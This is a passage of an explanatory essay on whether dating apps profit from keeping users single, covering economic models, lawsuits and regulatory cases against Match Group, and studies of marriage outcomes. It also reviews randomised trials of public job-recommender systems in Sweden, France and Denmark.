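An app could stall its users without anyone at the company having planned it. In *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019) compare a "fair" platform, which maximises its users' total satisfaction, with a "selfish" one, which maximises the number who come back. They assume that users give up after a terrible match, have no need to return after a perfect one, and are most likely to come back after something in between. If a user's satisfaction is $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, one simple formula for the probability of returning is $u(1-u)$. The selfish platform therefore aims for mediocre matches, because this probability is highest when $u$ is 0.5.

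"Price of anarchy" is a game theory term for how much is lost when people pursue their own interests. Here it means the users' total satisfaction under the selfish platform, in the worst case, as a share of the best possible total. With the simple formula, Abeliuk and colleagues prove that this share is at least 18%, however many users there are. They consider this good news because the proportion lost can't keep growing as dating sites do. The guarantee still allows for users losing up to 82% of the satisfaction they could have had, but the true loss could be far smaller.

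They then tested the two kinds of platform on people, using slot machines in place of dates. They recruited 113 participants for one study and 87 for each of two others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants thought they were playing a game about mining planets. In each of ten rounds, a participant could stay with the current machine, ask for a new one, or leave the game and collect six cents for every round left. These options stood for continuing to see the same person, going back to the app, and giving up on the app. The machines differed in average payout, and only one person at a time could have each machine.

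The fair algorithm assigned machines to maximise everyone's winnings. The selfish one assigned them to maximise requests for a new machine, and it learned from participants' choices which payoffs led to requests. Requests were at least 50% higher under the selfish algorithm. Participants earned up to twice as much under the fair one, and under the selfish one they earned less than they would have if machines had been assigned at random. Yet they weren't significantly more likely to leave under the selfish algorithm.

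In the study where good machines were rarest, people playing under the selfish algorithm earned on average exactly the six cents they could have had by not playing. The algorithm had no information about that amount. It had only learned which payoffs kept people asking for another machine, and these turned out to be just good enough to make leaving seem a mistake. In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model of social media, the most engaging content likewise gave users no net gain.

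The experiment's algorithms knew each machine's average payout, but a dating app can't hold back a user's best partner if it doesn't know who that is. It can predict likes, though, so it could prolong the search by holding back the people a user is most likely to match with. The experiment also had exceptions, with participants in a few groups earning up to one and a half times as much under the selfish algorithm as under the fair one.

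Abeliuk and colleagues find that competition would solve the problem in their model. If dissatisfied users go to another site and hardly ever return, even a selfish site does best by giving them the best matches it can. This works only if users notice that their matches are poor and the other site is a real rival. Someone who leaves Tinder for Hinge is still a customer of Match Group, which owns both. Tinder and Bumble have different owners, but Gieselmann cites an experiment suggesting that users see even these two as almost separate products.

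### Why users accept monthly fees and ads

In the table of high and low users, personal joining fees brought in 5, compared with 3.5 from stalling. A company that charged up front would also have no reason to keep people searching. Gieselmann offers two explanations for why not all apps charge up front.

The first is advertising. Many people won't give their card details to an app they have never tried, but will look at ads. In the example with three high users for every eight low ones, ads are more profitable than personal joining fees if they bring in more than about 1.4 units of revenue per unit of annoyance. The model assumes that ads can be this efficient, but whether real ads are is an empirical question.

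The second is overconfidence. Suppose some low users believe they are high and never learn otherwise. They turn down other low users because they expect to do better, and high users turn them down. They keep paying until they give up or meet someone elsewhere. If the chance of that is 5% in each round, they pay for about twenty rounds on average. In Gieselmann's example, where a quarter of users are high and the fee per round equals the value of a low user's realistic match, these overconfident users pay about twenty times what such a match would have been worth.

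An up-front fee would bring in far less from overconfident users than charging them by the round. In the example, charging by the round becomes more profitable overall once just 4.7% of users are overconfident, or 13.7% if those users drop out twice as fast. Their optimism also makes a monthly fee look cheap, because they expect to need the service for only a month or two.

It is harder to say how common such people are. Gieselmann cites research on American dating sites in which most users wrote to people more desirable than themselves. But sending a message takes almost no effort, so someone who knows he has a one in twenty chance may still sensibly try. The evidence from job seekers is more convincing. Unemployed people expect to find work sooner than they do, and they don't lower their expectations enough as the months go by. A dater may find it even harder to learn, because rejection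 on an app usually means getting no reply.

The explanation would also fit how unevenly people spend. Gieselmann mentions reports that fewer than 10% of Tinder's users bring in a disproportionate share of its revenue, and that heavy users spend ten times the average of about $30. Some of these heavy users may be overconfident, but others may be rich, impatient or using the extra features successfully, and spending figures alone don't distinguish between them.

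### The companies' reply

Match Group told Planet Money that it gives users great experiences "so they champion our brands". A serious argument supports this claim, even if the claim sounds like public relations.

Gieselmann assumes that new users arrive at a fixed rate however well the app works, as do Antler and colleagues. This leaves out the industry's main defence, which is that successful matches bring in new users. A dating app loses most of its users within months whether they find a partner or not, so it always needs new ones, and single people ask their friends which app to try. A couple who met on Hinge may recommend it to single friends for years.

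Failure spreads by word of mouth too. If every user who gives up puts off friends who would have brought in $B$, the expected revenue from a user becomes

$$V = \frac{f + Rh - Bd}{h + d}$$

This rises with $h$ if $R + B$ is greater than $f/d$. With a fee of $20 and a 10% chance of giving up each month, the threshold is still $200. A success worth $120 wouldn't be enough by itself, but if each failure also costs $100 in lost business, the total is $220, and the company gains by helping its users find partners.

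Couples also separate, and may then return to the app that worked last time. If four in ten successful users eventually return and are worth as much to the company as they were the first time, each successful user needs to bring in an average of only a little more than 0.6 new users, rather than more than one. But this part of the defence brings back the conflict in Antler and colleagues' model, because the company profits from the return only if the relationship ends.

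The reply could well be right for an app that grows mainly by word of mouth. It is less convincing for an app that everybody already knows, or one that earns most of its revenue from a few heavy spenders who never find a partner. There are no published figures on how many people join because of a couple who met on the app, so an outsider can't tell which side of the threshold a given company is on. For now, it is plausible to suspect that companies have an incentive to keep their users single, especially if they charge small monthly fees and face little competition.

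A company can also gain from helping users find partners without knowing it. Suppose a success is worth $300, and engineers give half of their users a new ranking that doubles the chance of finding a partner. Each user with the new ranking is worth $250, compared with $233 for the others. But the friends who join because of the extra couples arrive later, and the app assigns them to either half of the test at random. The engineers see only the fees, which are $100 for the new ranking and $133 for the old one, so a change that would raise revenue by 7% appears to cut it by 25%. To see the benefit, they would have to compare whole cities, as Rios and colleagues did in Texas, and run the test for a year or two instead of a week.

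## What platforms have been shown to do, and what happens to their users

A dating company may have a motive to keep its users single but not act on it. If it does act on it, its users may still be better off than they would be without the app. An app that wasn't designed to delay users in finding a partner may also leave them worse off. The economic models cover only the motive. Most of the public evidence on what companies do comes from lawsuits and regulators, and learning what happens to users requires separate studies of marriages, couples and well-being.

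### The lawsuit over addictive design

On Valentine's Day 2024, six users sued Match Group in a federal court in California on behalf of everyone who had bought subscriptions to Tinder, Hinge or The League. Their central claim was that Match deliberately gave its apps game-like features that "lock users into a perpetual pay-to-play loop" (Ortutay, 2024, *Dateless?*).

Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Match's dating apps present profiles as a game with unpredictable rewards, send notifications that play on the fear of missing a match, and reward people for constant use. It also objects to the limits on likes. Free users got 100 likes a day on Tinder and 8 on Hinge, and Match sold subscriptions that removed the limit. One plaintiff had paid $24.99 for a week of Tinder Platinum, and another had bought Roses on Hinge at $3.99 each.

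A limit on likes can help users, because people take a like more seriously when the sender has only a few to give. But this works only if the limit applies to everyone. Once a company sells exemptions, subscribers can send popular people far more likes, and a free user's eight likes are more likely to go unread. Selling exemptions is hard to defend as a way of protecting anyone's attention, but it is a common way to sell subscriptions and doesn't show that Match wants its users to fail.

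The evidence of intent was weak. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that Match gets 98% of its revenue directly from users and emphasises revenue growth in its letters to investors, which shows a motive at most. Except when describing their own experiences, the plaintiffs made their allegations "upon information and belief", meaning they believed them but didn't know them first-hand. They also alleged that Match holds internal data demonstrating compulsive use. If the case had gone ahead, they could have demanded to see any such data.

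Match called the claims "preposterous", arguing that countless people had deleted the apps after starting relationships through them, according to Top Class Actions. This fairly answers the charge that the apps don't work, but an app could find partners for half its users and still keep the rest from finding them. Match also argued that the plaintiffs had all agreed to arbitration, a private alternative to court, when they signed up, as Berg (2024) reports in *Tinder, Hinge Seek Arb. In 'Preposterous' Addictive Apps Suit*.

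In December 2024 the judge agreed with Match that the dispute had to go to arbitration. The plaintiffs had argued that the arbitration agreement was "unconscionable", but the ruling meant each of them had to bring a claim alone, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024). The court case ended a year later, MLex reported in *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025). No court has ruled on whether the apps are addictive or whether Match designed them to be.

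Law Street Media reports that a suit accusing Bumble of exaggerating the effects of two paid features also went to arbitration (*Dating App False Ad Class Action Against Bumble Shifts to Arbitration*). Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2025) argues that confidential arbitration helps platforms protect their finances and reputation, while court cases offer public scrutiny and orders that cover all users. Arbitration also makes outsiders less likely to see the internal documents that could settle the question of intent.

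### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, got further with a case about billing. Match.com had promised six free months to subscribers who did not "meet someone special". In 2019 the FTC accused Match of failing to make clear that subscribers first had to meet several onerous requirements. It also accused Match of making subscriptions hard to cancel, and of keeping customers' money but locking them out after they unsuccessfully disputed a charge.

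In August 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million, spell out the terms of its guarantees, stop punishing customers who dispute charges and make cancelling simple. A judge issued the order the next day, according to *Owner of Match.com, OkCupid, Other Dating Sites Will Pay $14M* (2025). In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025), Match said it "admits no liability". None of the terms the FTC announced concerns whom the apps show or how soon users find a partner.

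Even an honest version of the guarantee would have given Match little reason to improve its matching. Serving another member costs a website almost nothing, and a disappointed customer who stays for six free months gives paying members another profile to look at.

One FTC allegation comes closer to the worry about delay. According to Global Dating Insights, the FTC accused Match of encouraging people to subscribe by notifying them of messages from accounts Match had already flagged as likely fraudulent. The FTC did not list this charge when it announced the settlement, and the announced terms don't address it.

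The gravest accusation against the company is that Hinge and Tinder could remove serial rapists but don't. Rape survivors made this claim in a December 2025 lawsuit, which The Markup reported in *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of “Accommodating Rapists”* (2025). Even if they win, the case won't show whether the apps prolong anyone's search for a partner.

### Paying to reach a profile

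Match.com shows members up to three selected profiles a day, called Highlights. A member can dismiss a Highlight or send it a "Super Like". Match sells Super Likes in packages and includes a limited number in some subscriptions. In June 2026 a subscriber, Joseph Caetano, sued, alleging that the site presents these profiles as especially compatible but doesn't make clear before people subscribe that contacting them may cost extra. He had believed that his Platinum subscription would let him contact other members without paying more. The court has not decided the case, according to Subscription Insider's *Match.com Faces Proposed Class Action Over Paid Add-Ons* (2026).

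Nobody has shown that a dating site can identify a member's most compatible matches. If Match.com could, it would be charging subscribers extra for something many of them thought they had already bought. Otherwise, members who pay to reach the Highlights are mostly paying for a label, and those who skip them lose little.

Super Likes also give the sender priority placement with the recipient. Nobody has caught a company secretly changing the order in which it shows profiles to delay people, but Match.com openly sells places in that order. If the order was already the best one for the recipient, a paid placement makes it slightly worse. The defence is that paying shows keen interest, which the recipient may want to know about. But a small free allowance for everyone, like Hinge's one free Rose a week, also makes people choose carefully, without favouring those with more money.

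From 2015, Tinder also charged Californians aged about 30 and over more than younger users for its premium services. In January 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $60.5 million settlement with the users who were charged more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tinder $60.5 Million Age Bias Class Action Deal Gets Early Nod* (2026). Limits on personal pricing are fair to older users, but they could give platforms slightly more reason to stall, because personal pricing removes that reason in Gieselmann's model.

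### Whether anyone has shown a deliberately worsened ranking

Nobody has publicly shown that a dating company deliberately worsened its ranking to keep users single. OkCupid gave users false match scores to test its formula and told them afterwards. A recruiting firm, not a dating company, tried out less effective technology because its clients were leaving too soon. Match Group says it gave up about $8 million in a quarter for tests and changes meant to improve Tinder, which is some evidence against deliberate worsening.

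The Texas experiment shows how a ranking can be poor without anyone intending it. The app's managers wanted matches, but their algorithm favoured likes. If the researchers' better algorithm had cut revenue and the managers had rejected it for that reason, users would have been just as badly off as if someone had sabotaged a good ranking. Rejecting a better algorithm to protect revenue seems a more likely kind of misconduct than sabotage, and it would be harder to prove, because a company has many innocent reasons for not adopting a change.

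There is no public record of an internal test in which one ranking led to more relationships and the company chose the other because it earned more, which would be the best evidence. Users can't easily reconstruct such a record from their own data either. In November 2026 Ireland's data protection regulator fined the Match subsidiary behind Tinder €11 million over a tool called Download My Data, which left out some categories of data and only summarised others, without telling users (Smalley, 2026, *Match fined $10 million for alleged Tinder privacy violations*). The regulator said Tinder had to be open about what was missing, but did not say the tool had to provide everything.

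The Irish Data Protection Commission fined MTCH €11 million in a final decision dated 13 November, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026). Tinder is challenging the fine in the High Court. The company says the app's primary purpose is to help people "make meaningful connections" and encourage them to meet in person, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026).

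Even an app designed to find people a partner quickly could leave them swiping for months with little to show for it, the experience that makes many daters suspect stalling. If nobody can predict compatibility, even a ranking designed to serve the user will contain mostly people who don't suit them. Popular people also get more likes than they can read. Ershov and colleagues cite a 2016 figure from Hinge that only one swipe in 500 led to an exchange of phone numbers. At that rate, someone who swiped on 50 profiles a day would get a number about every ten days.

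A platform may also have too few women. The South Korean platform that Çeldir studied had about five men for every woman. Even if every woman had paired off with a man, about four in five men would have been left without a partner, however the platform ranked its users.

Users who soon find a partner leave the app, so those who remain are not representative of everyone who joins. Suppose 100 people join each month. Half find someone and leave after a month, and the other half search for a year and give up. At any time the app has 50 users of the first kind and 600 of the second. More than nine in ten current users will therefore leave without a partner, although half of those who join find one within a month.

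A bad experience, even one shared by millions of people, is therefore weak evidence of stalling, but this doesn't show that the companies are innocent.

### Marriages and divorces in American counties

Ershov and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to measure what online dating does to people's lives. They used panels of people who let companies record their browsing or app use, covering dating websites from 2002 to 2013 and mobile apps from 2017 to 2023, without the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. For each county and year, they calculated how often the average panel member used a dating service, and compared this with the county's marriages and divorces a year later. These are their estimates of what follows a 1% rise in use:

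| Whose use rises by 1% | Marriages | Divorces |
|---|---|---|
| **Websites, 2002–2013** | | |
| All users | no clear effect | +0.50% |
| Users under 35 | +0.23% | no clear effect |
| Users 35 and over | no clear effect | +0.47% |
| **Apps, 2017–2023** | | |
| All users | −0.40% | −0.33% |
| Users of casual apps | −0.16% | no clear effect |
| Users of apps for serious relationships | −0.18% | −0.33% |
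| Users of LGBTQ+ apps | +0.009% | no clear effect |

Apps for people who want a serious relationship reduced marriages about as much as casual apps did. LGBTQ+ apps were the exception, perhaps because their users had few ways to meet before.

A simple comparison of counties would not show what dating services cause. A county with many single people will have a lot of app use whether or not the apps affect marriage. Ershov and colleagues first removed lasting differences between counties and changes that affected the whole country. They then used an instrument, meaning something that changes app use in a county but has no other effect on its marriages. Their instrument was mainly use in other counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. An app is more useful when more people nearby are on it, so if Tinder catches on in one county, it should spread to the next and then to the one beyond. In its simplest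 form, the estimate is a ratio:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{change in marriages that goes with neighbours' use}}{\text{change in own use that goes with neighbours' use}}$$

In an invented example, when use among a county's neighbours rises by 1%, the county's own use rises by 0.05% and its marriages fall by 0.02%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an effect on marriages of −0.40% for each 1% rise in the county's own use.

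This works only if app use in neighbouring counties affects a county's marriages solely through the county's own app use, which may not be true. If rents rise across a region, for example, people in all its counties may put off marrying and spend more evenings on their phones. Apps also let people see profiles up to 160 kilometres away, so a new user in one county may marry someone in another, or tempt them away from a partner, without changing how often anyone in the second county opens an app.

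Small violations matter here because the instrument is weak. In the invented example, if rents caused the 0.02% fall in marriages, the true effect of apps would be zero, but dividing by 0.05 would give an estimate of −0.40%. Economists often want an instrument's F-statistic, which measures its strength, to be at least 10. The version that Ershov and colleagues treat as a warning sign is between 2 and 3 for the app results. Ordinary regressions without the instrument found almost no relationship between app use and marriages, though noisy data and other biases could be hiding a real effect, as Ershov and colleagues argue.

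In one check, they replaced nearby counties with random ones, and the effects disappeared. This makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a shared regional factor such as rents, because random counties don't share those either. In another, they used counties further away, up to 200 kilometres. The estimates pointed in the same direction and the instrument became stronger, which is a little odd if its strength comes from people joining apps that their neighbours use, though a wider ring also contains more counties.

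Another of their results suggests that the method overstates the effects of app use. They estimate that a 1% rise in app use increases the share of married couples who are of the same race by 0.064%, so a 10% rise would increase the share by about half a percentage point within a year. Only about 3% of married couples in any year are newlyweds, so about one in six new couples would have to be same-race instead of mixed. It is hard to believe that a modest rise in app use would change that many couples. Apps may well push people towards partners of their own race, but probably by much less than the estimate implies.

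Even if the marriage estimates are right, they don't show that users are worse off, and Ershov and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about welfare. Some of the missing marriages might have been unhappy, and others might only be late. Ershov and colleagues cite a survey in which the median couple took one to two years to marry, so many couples who meet on an app won't appear in the next year's records. The fall in divorces could mean that the remaining marriages are better. Ershov and colleagues think it more likely reflects the fall in marriages, since people who don't marry can't divorce. But that effect would take years to show up, because few couples divorce within months of their wedding.

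We also can't tell from the estimates whether companies stall their users. Ershov and colleagues explain their findings with a model in which no company does this. In the model, swiping makes it easy to look at one more person, so people become choosier and fewer pairs accept each other. Tinder might reduce marriages in this way even if a well-meaning charity ran it.

### Students and couples

*The impact of dating apps on young adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2023, summarised by Ershov and colleagues) is a narrower study with a cleaner comparison. It estimates Tinder's effect on students by using the app's early promotion through fraternities and sororities on American campuses. Among fraternity and sorority members, Tinder increased sexual activity, sexual assault and sexually transmitted diseases, but the study found no evidence that it affected the quality of relationships. These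 results, particularly the rise in assaults, are better evidence of harm than the county figures. However, they concern young students and an early version of one app, and the harm came from more meetings rather than from a delayed search.

In 2013 Cacioppo and colleagues found that Americans who had met their spouses online were more satisfied with their marriages and less likely to have split up than those who had met elsewhere. eHarmony paid for that study, and most of the couples had met before swipe-based apps existed. Later results are less favorable. Ershov and colleagues cite Potarca (2020), who found no difference in relationship quality between couples in Switzerland who had met online and those who had not, and Sharabi and Dorrance Hall (2024), who found that people who had met online were less satisfied with their marriages. In a survey of people in 50 countries, Kowal and colleagues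 (2025) also found lower satisfaction and less love among those who had met online.

The apps may have become worse at producing happy couples since 2013, but their users have also changed. The early sites attracted people who were willing to fill in long questionnaires and pay a monthly fee, and who may have been unusually keen to marry. Today almost anyone might use an app, including people who have had trouble finding a partner elsewhere. Couples who met online have also generally been together for less time. Researchers can adjust for age and relationship length, but it is much harder to adjust for how easy someone is to live with.

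These comparisons also leave out people who never found a partner. An app whose couples were slightly less happy might still leave its users better off overall if it produced twice as many couples. An app that produced very happy couples but kept everyone else searching for a decade would look excellent in a study of couples.

### Compulsive use and well-being

The lawyers who sued Match cited an eHarmony survey in which 90% of singles said they were "addicted" to dating apps and 12% had checked one while on a date. They also cited figures from Badoo, another dating company, for 5,000 British people aged 18 to 30. The men spent 85 minutes a day on dating apps and the women 79.

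These figures are poor evidence of addiction. People use the word loosely, as when they say they are addicted to chocolate, and both companies had a product to promote. Long hours don't establish compulsion either. Someone who spends ten hours a week applying for jobs may be miserable, but we wouldn't usually call it compulsive. Use is compulsive when people keep using a platform against their own better judgement, so researchers have to ask them whether they wanted to stop and had tried.

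Research on mood has a similar weakness. Ershov and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Holtzhausen and colleagues in which people who used swiping apps had more anxiety and depression, and a 2025 survey in which 78% of Generation Z respondents reported dating app burnout. But lonely and anxious people may be more likely to download a dating app, and a survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish that from an effect of the app.

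Researchers could learn more by paying a random half of a large group of users to delete their apps for three months, then comparing the two groups' moods and how many new people they had met. Economists have run trials like this with Facebook. But such a trial would measure only what happens when one person quits while everyone else carries on. A woman who deletes Hinge in a city where all the single men use it may well feel lonelier, but if everyone deleted it, people might go back to meeting at parties and she might be happier than before. Maia Haworth, a 27-year-old in Chicago, told Marketplace about a Hinge date who had taken ketamine before they met. She still plans to keep swiping because the apps feel essential to modern dating, which sounds more like a lack of alternatives than addiction.

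### Falling sales and the sale of Bumble

If users could tell that an app was serving them badly, they should eventually stop paying for it, and this may be happening. Tinder and Match Group as a whole both have about 5% fewer paying users than a year ago. In October 2026 Bumble agreed to a sale to the investment firm Ithaca Holdings for $1.3 billion, less than a tenth of the roughly $14 billion it was worth when it went public in 2021. The sale had not closed by mid-November. Bumble was losing money, had been losing subscribers for years, and had announced in 2025 that it would cut 30% of its staff, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (2026).

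The fall in Bumble's share price is a poor measure of how users feel, since it also depends on how optimistic investors were in 2021. The loss of subscribers is better evidence, but it has at least two explanations. Users may have given up on an app that didn't work. Or, as SEXTECHGUIDE suggests, many of Bumble's original millennial users may have left the dating pool. Some presumably left because they had found partners, perhaps on Bumble, and younger people didn't replace them. Bumble's financial accounts would look much the same under either explanation.

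To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many relationships each app produces per user. If users leave because of poor results, the apps that produce the fewest should be losing customers fastest. The companies don't publish those figures, so users can't compare apps by them either. Users can react to boredom, rude messages and bad dates, and the companies are responding to that. A research analyst told Marketplace that the industry had relied on offering an abundance of swipes and that many brands are now moving towards more personal interactions. Tinder, for example, has added a tab for in-person events.

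Users' discontent has also been slow to reduce the companies' revenue. In the American phone data that Ershov and colleagues used, dating app use fell steadily after 2019, but the industry's worldwide revenue didn't fall until 2025. If the two figures are comparable, companies earned more for several years from people who used their apps less.

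## Job matching, where the outcome can be measured

Randomised trials of public job recommenders show how much matching software achieves when its owner has no reason to prolong the search. A public employment service saves on benefits when people find work quickly, and official records show who has a job and what they earn. A dating company, by contrast, may lose money when its users succeed, and outsiders can't see how often they do. Choosing a job is otherwise much like choosing a partner, because it shapes years of a person's life and the employer has to want the applicant too.

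### More applications, few extra jobs

The largest of these trials ran on Platsbanken, the Swedish public employment service's job board, which carries almost all the country's vacancies. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching*, built a recommender that suggests vacancies that people with similar click histories have looked at. From April 2021 to March 2022, a random half of 1.9 million users saw its suggestions, which could include only a random half of 605,000 vacancies.

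Users who received suggestions sent 31% more applications to the recommended jobs but fewer to other jobs, and their daily total didn't clearly change. Among the roughly 245,000 who had registered with the service, the share with any earnings in the following months rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 60.5%. This is a relative increase of 0.7% (0.6% in another version of the abstract by Le Barbanchon and colleagues). The gain may have come from where people applied, because the suggested jobs had attracted fewer clicks than the ones people found themselves.

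When the researchers followed individual users and recommended vacancies over a longer period, they did find more applications. They estimated that these alone would have raised hiring into those jobs by 3.1%. The actual increase was smaller, about 2%, mostly because the extra applications went to jobs that were harder to get. Employers with recommended vacancies received 2% more applications but didn't detectably hire more people. An increase in hiring that small would be hard to detect, so we can't tell how many of the jobs were additional and how many would otherwise have gone to someone else.

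*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) reports a French trial in which researchers emailed about 530,000 job seekers the names of a few firms likely to hire, and compared them with 270,000 who got no email. The researchers chose the firms to maximise total employment, allowing for the competition the emails would create. A quarter of the recipients clicked on a link. But after four months, when the first Covid lockdown ended the comparison, about 19% of each group had found a job.

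The recommendations seem to have been good. One in 143 applications to the recommended firms led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied at random among all the firms the service considered likely to hire. But people applied to only about 7.3% of the firms in their emails, and Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have applied to 6.2% anyway.

Bob Emploi, a French website run by a nonprofit, gave tailored advice on how to search for work but listed no jobs, as its evaluators explained on VoxEU. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment*, followed 212,277 people for 18 months. Encouragement to use the site raised its use by 27 percentage points, and users felt more supported in their search, but they were no more likely to find work. A company that judged the site by use or satisfaction would have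 called it a success. According to What Works Growth, participants in an early British trial of online advice got more interviews, but the trial found no significant effect on whether they got a job, though its sample was small.

### When everyone gets the same advice

Suppose 100 people compete for 50 jobs, and advice helps half of them take 30 of the jobs. Now 60% of the advised group are employed, compared with 40% of the others, so the advice looks excellent, but still only 50 people have jobs. To detect this, researchers have to vary how many people in an area get help, as well as who gets it. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects*, did this for job placement assistance in 235 French labour markets, helping anywhere from none to all of the eligible job seekers in each.

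Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) used the same idea for an online dashboard in Denmark, described in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*. Their trial covered about 92,000 people on unemployment benefit, who had to log in to the public job site every week. Some saw suggestions for other occupations, some saw the number of local vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, and others saw both. The table gives the extra hours that people who got advice worked over the next year, compared with people in similar areas who got none. The average total for the year was 779 hours.

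| Share of job seekers in the area who got advice | Suggested occupations | Local vacancies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +76 | +73 | +52 |
| 50–75% | +3 | +20 | +4 |
| Over 75% | −13 | −6 | −10 |

The advice raised working hours by up to 10% in areas where few people got it, but where more than three quarters got it, those people did about as well as people without it. A comparison that ignored differences between areas would have found a gain of around 2% from the vacancy-count version and no clear effect from the other two. A small pilot could therefore have persuaded the government to give the advice to everyone, even though it works only if most people don't have it.

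The dashboard based its suggestions on the five most common moves out of each occupation, so people with similar backgrounds saw similar suggestions. Application data suggest that they competed with each other for the same jobs. People without advice did no worse, and may have gained slightly because the others were applying elsewhere.

The size of the gain in the first row is a little hard to believe, because across all areas the suggestions raised the share of applications that went to suggested occupations only from 26.5% to 27.1%. But Altmann and colleagues found no significant differences between the areas among people who had been unemployed there a year earlier, before the dashboard existed.

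Crowding was only a minor problem in Sweden, although half the users there saw suggestions. This may be because the Swedish lists were personal, named particular vacancies and left out the most popular 15%. A French trial, part of a project to build recommenders for the public employment service, should provide more evidence on whether better design can prevent crowding. About 90% of job seekers in some small markets get weekly suggestions, compared with 25% in others and none in the rest, according to Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search*. The trial covers 3,060 of these markets and is due to end on 31 December 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France*. The project is also developing a method that spreads applicants across vacancies instead of finding the best list for each person separately.

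### A job people like or a job they can get

Even without crowding, a well-meaning service has to decide what to rank by. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, start from a simple model. If a job would be worth $u$ more to someone than staying unemployed, an application succeeds with probability $p$, and applying costs $k$ in time and effort, the expected gain from applying is

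$$p\,u - k$$

The full model also includes the pain of rejection and tastes that the software can't observe. In this invented example, applying costs 1:

| Job | Worth to her ($u$) | Chance of getting it ($p$) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2% | 1 |
| B | 50 | 6% | **2** |
| C | 15 | 10% | 0.5 |

B is the best suggestion, although ranking the jobs by what she wants puts A first and ranking them by her chance of being hired puts C first. She would apply to all three if she saw them, so her applications wouldn't show that B is worth four times as much to her as C.

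The two simple rankings differ a lot. For the average French job seeker in the study, the vacancy with the best predicted chance of a hire came 2,027th when the software ranked vacancies by stated criteria such as occupation, location and pay. The vacancy that best fitted those criteria came 4,403rd when ranked by predicted chance of a hire.

Bied and colleagues compared several rankings in two experiments, with about 19,000 participants in 2022 and 31,000 in 2023. In the first, participants gave the highest ratings to a mixture of the two simple rankings. In the second, a ranking that predicted applications led to about twice as many applications as the one based on stated criteria. But another mixture, which combined stated criteria with an improved prediction of hires, led to nearly twice as many hires per application as the ranking that predicted applications. The stated-criteria ranking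 led to only about one hire for every 2,400 vacancies shown. Hires were too rare to establish which ranking led to the most.

The researchers therefore used their model to estimate how much each ranking improved job seekers' prospects. The ranking based on predicted applications came close to the best possible one. This is fairly good news for commercial job sites, since applying takes effort and seems to be a reasonable guide to what helps the applicant. However, the model assumes that people know their chances when they apply, and it leaves out competition between them, which eliminated the gains in Denmark.

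### LinkedIn's experiments with new contacts

A recommender can affect people's careers without suggesting any jobs. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature suggests new contacts. The company randomly varied how many of these suggestions were weak ties, meaning people with few contacts in common with the user, and how many were strong ties, according to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*.

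Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) analysed five years of these experiments in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*. In that time, the more than 20 million people involved formed 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. Weak ties helped people move to new jobs more than strong ties did, though the very weakest weren't the most useful. MIT News reports that the advantage was clearest in more digital industries, and that several of the researchers were current or former LinkedIn employees.

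LinkedIn changed who got which jobs by adjusting a list that most people probably gave little thought to. This supports the premise that a system's selections can change users' lives, at least in their work, but it doesn't show that the new jobs were better than the old ones. Later trials, including those in Sweden and France, have directly tested suggesting vacancies and employers to people, and have used official employment records to track what happened to them.

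### Who pays for the search

A public service has a financial reason to get people into any job quickly, even a poor one, but none to keep them unemployed.

A job board that employers pay has less reason than a dating app to keep a particular person searching. It loses no subscription when a job seeker finds work, and an employer who fills one post may come back with another. But if employers pay for each click or application, the board also earns money from applications that have no chance of success. It may send too many people to the same advertisement, or favour the employers who pay most.

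A site that charges job seekers a monthly fee loses revenue when they stop searching, much like a dating company. The conflict of interest is probably milder for the job site, because people with jobs may keep paying to make contacts or watch for something better, while most people with partners don't keep a dating subscription.

A recommender's incentives can also favour successful matches. Online marketplaces for freelance work commonly take a share of what the worker earns, so they make money when people are hired. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* describes an experiment on an online labour market that recommended workers to employers. Employers who received recommendations for technical vacancies filled 20% more of them than employers who did not, with no sign that they hired fewer of the other candidates.

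The owner's motive doesn't determine what the software is built to predict. According to Bied and colleagues, Indeed's system predicts clicks and applications, CareerBuilder's predicts applications, and LinkedIn's predicts applications and which jobs people save. The Swedish public employment service's recommender learned from clicks alone, because data protection law, as Swedish authorities usually interpret it, let researchers use employment records to evaluate the recommender but didn't let the service use them to run it.

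### From a job to a good job

Official records also show less about the quality of jobs than about how many people found them. In the French trial with emails, the only hint of a gain was a 0.14 percentage point rise in short-term contracts. The number of people who found long-term contracts didn't increase. In the Danish areas where advice worked, hours and earnings rose by similar proportions, which suggests that people found more work rather than better-paid work.

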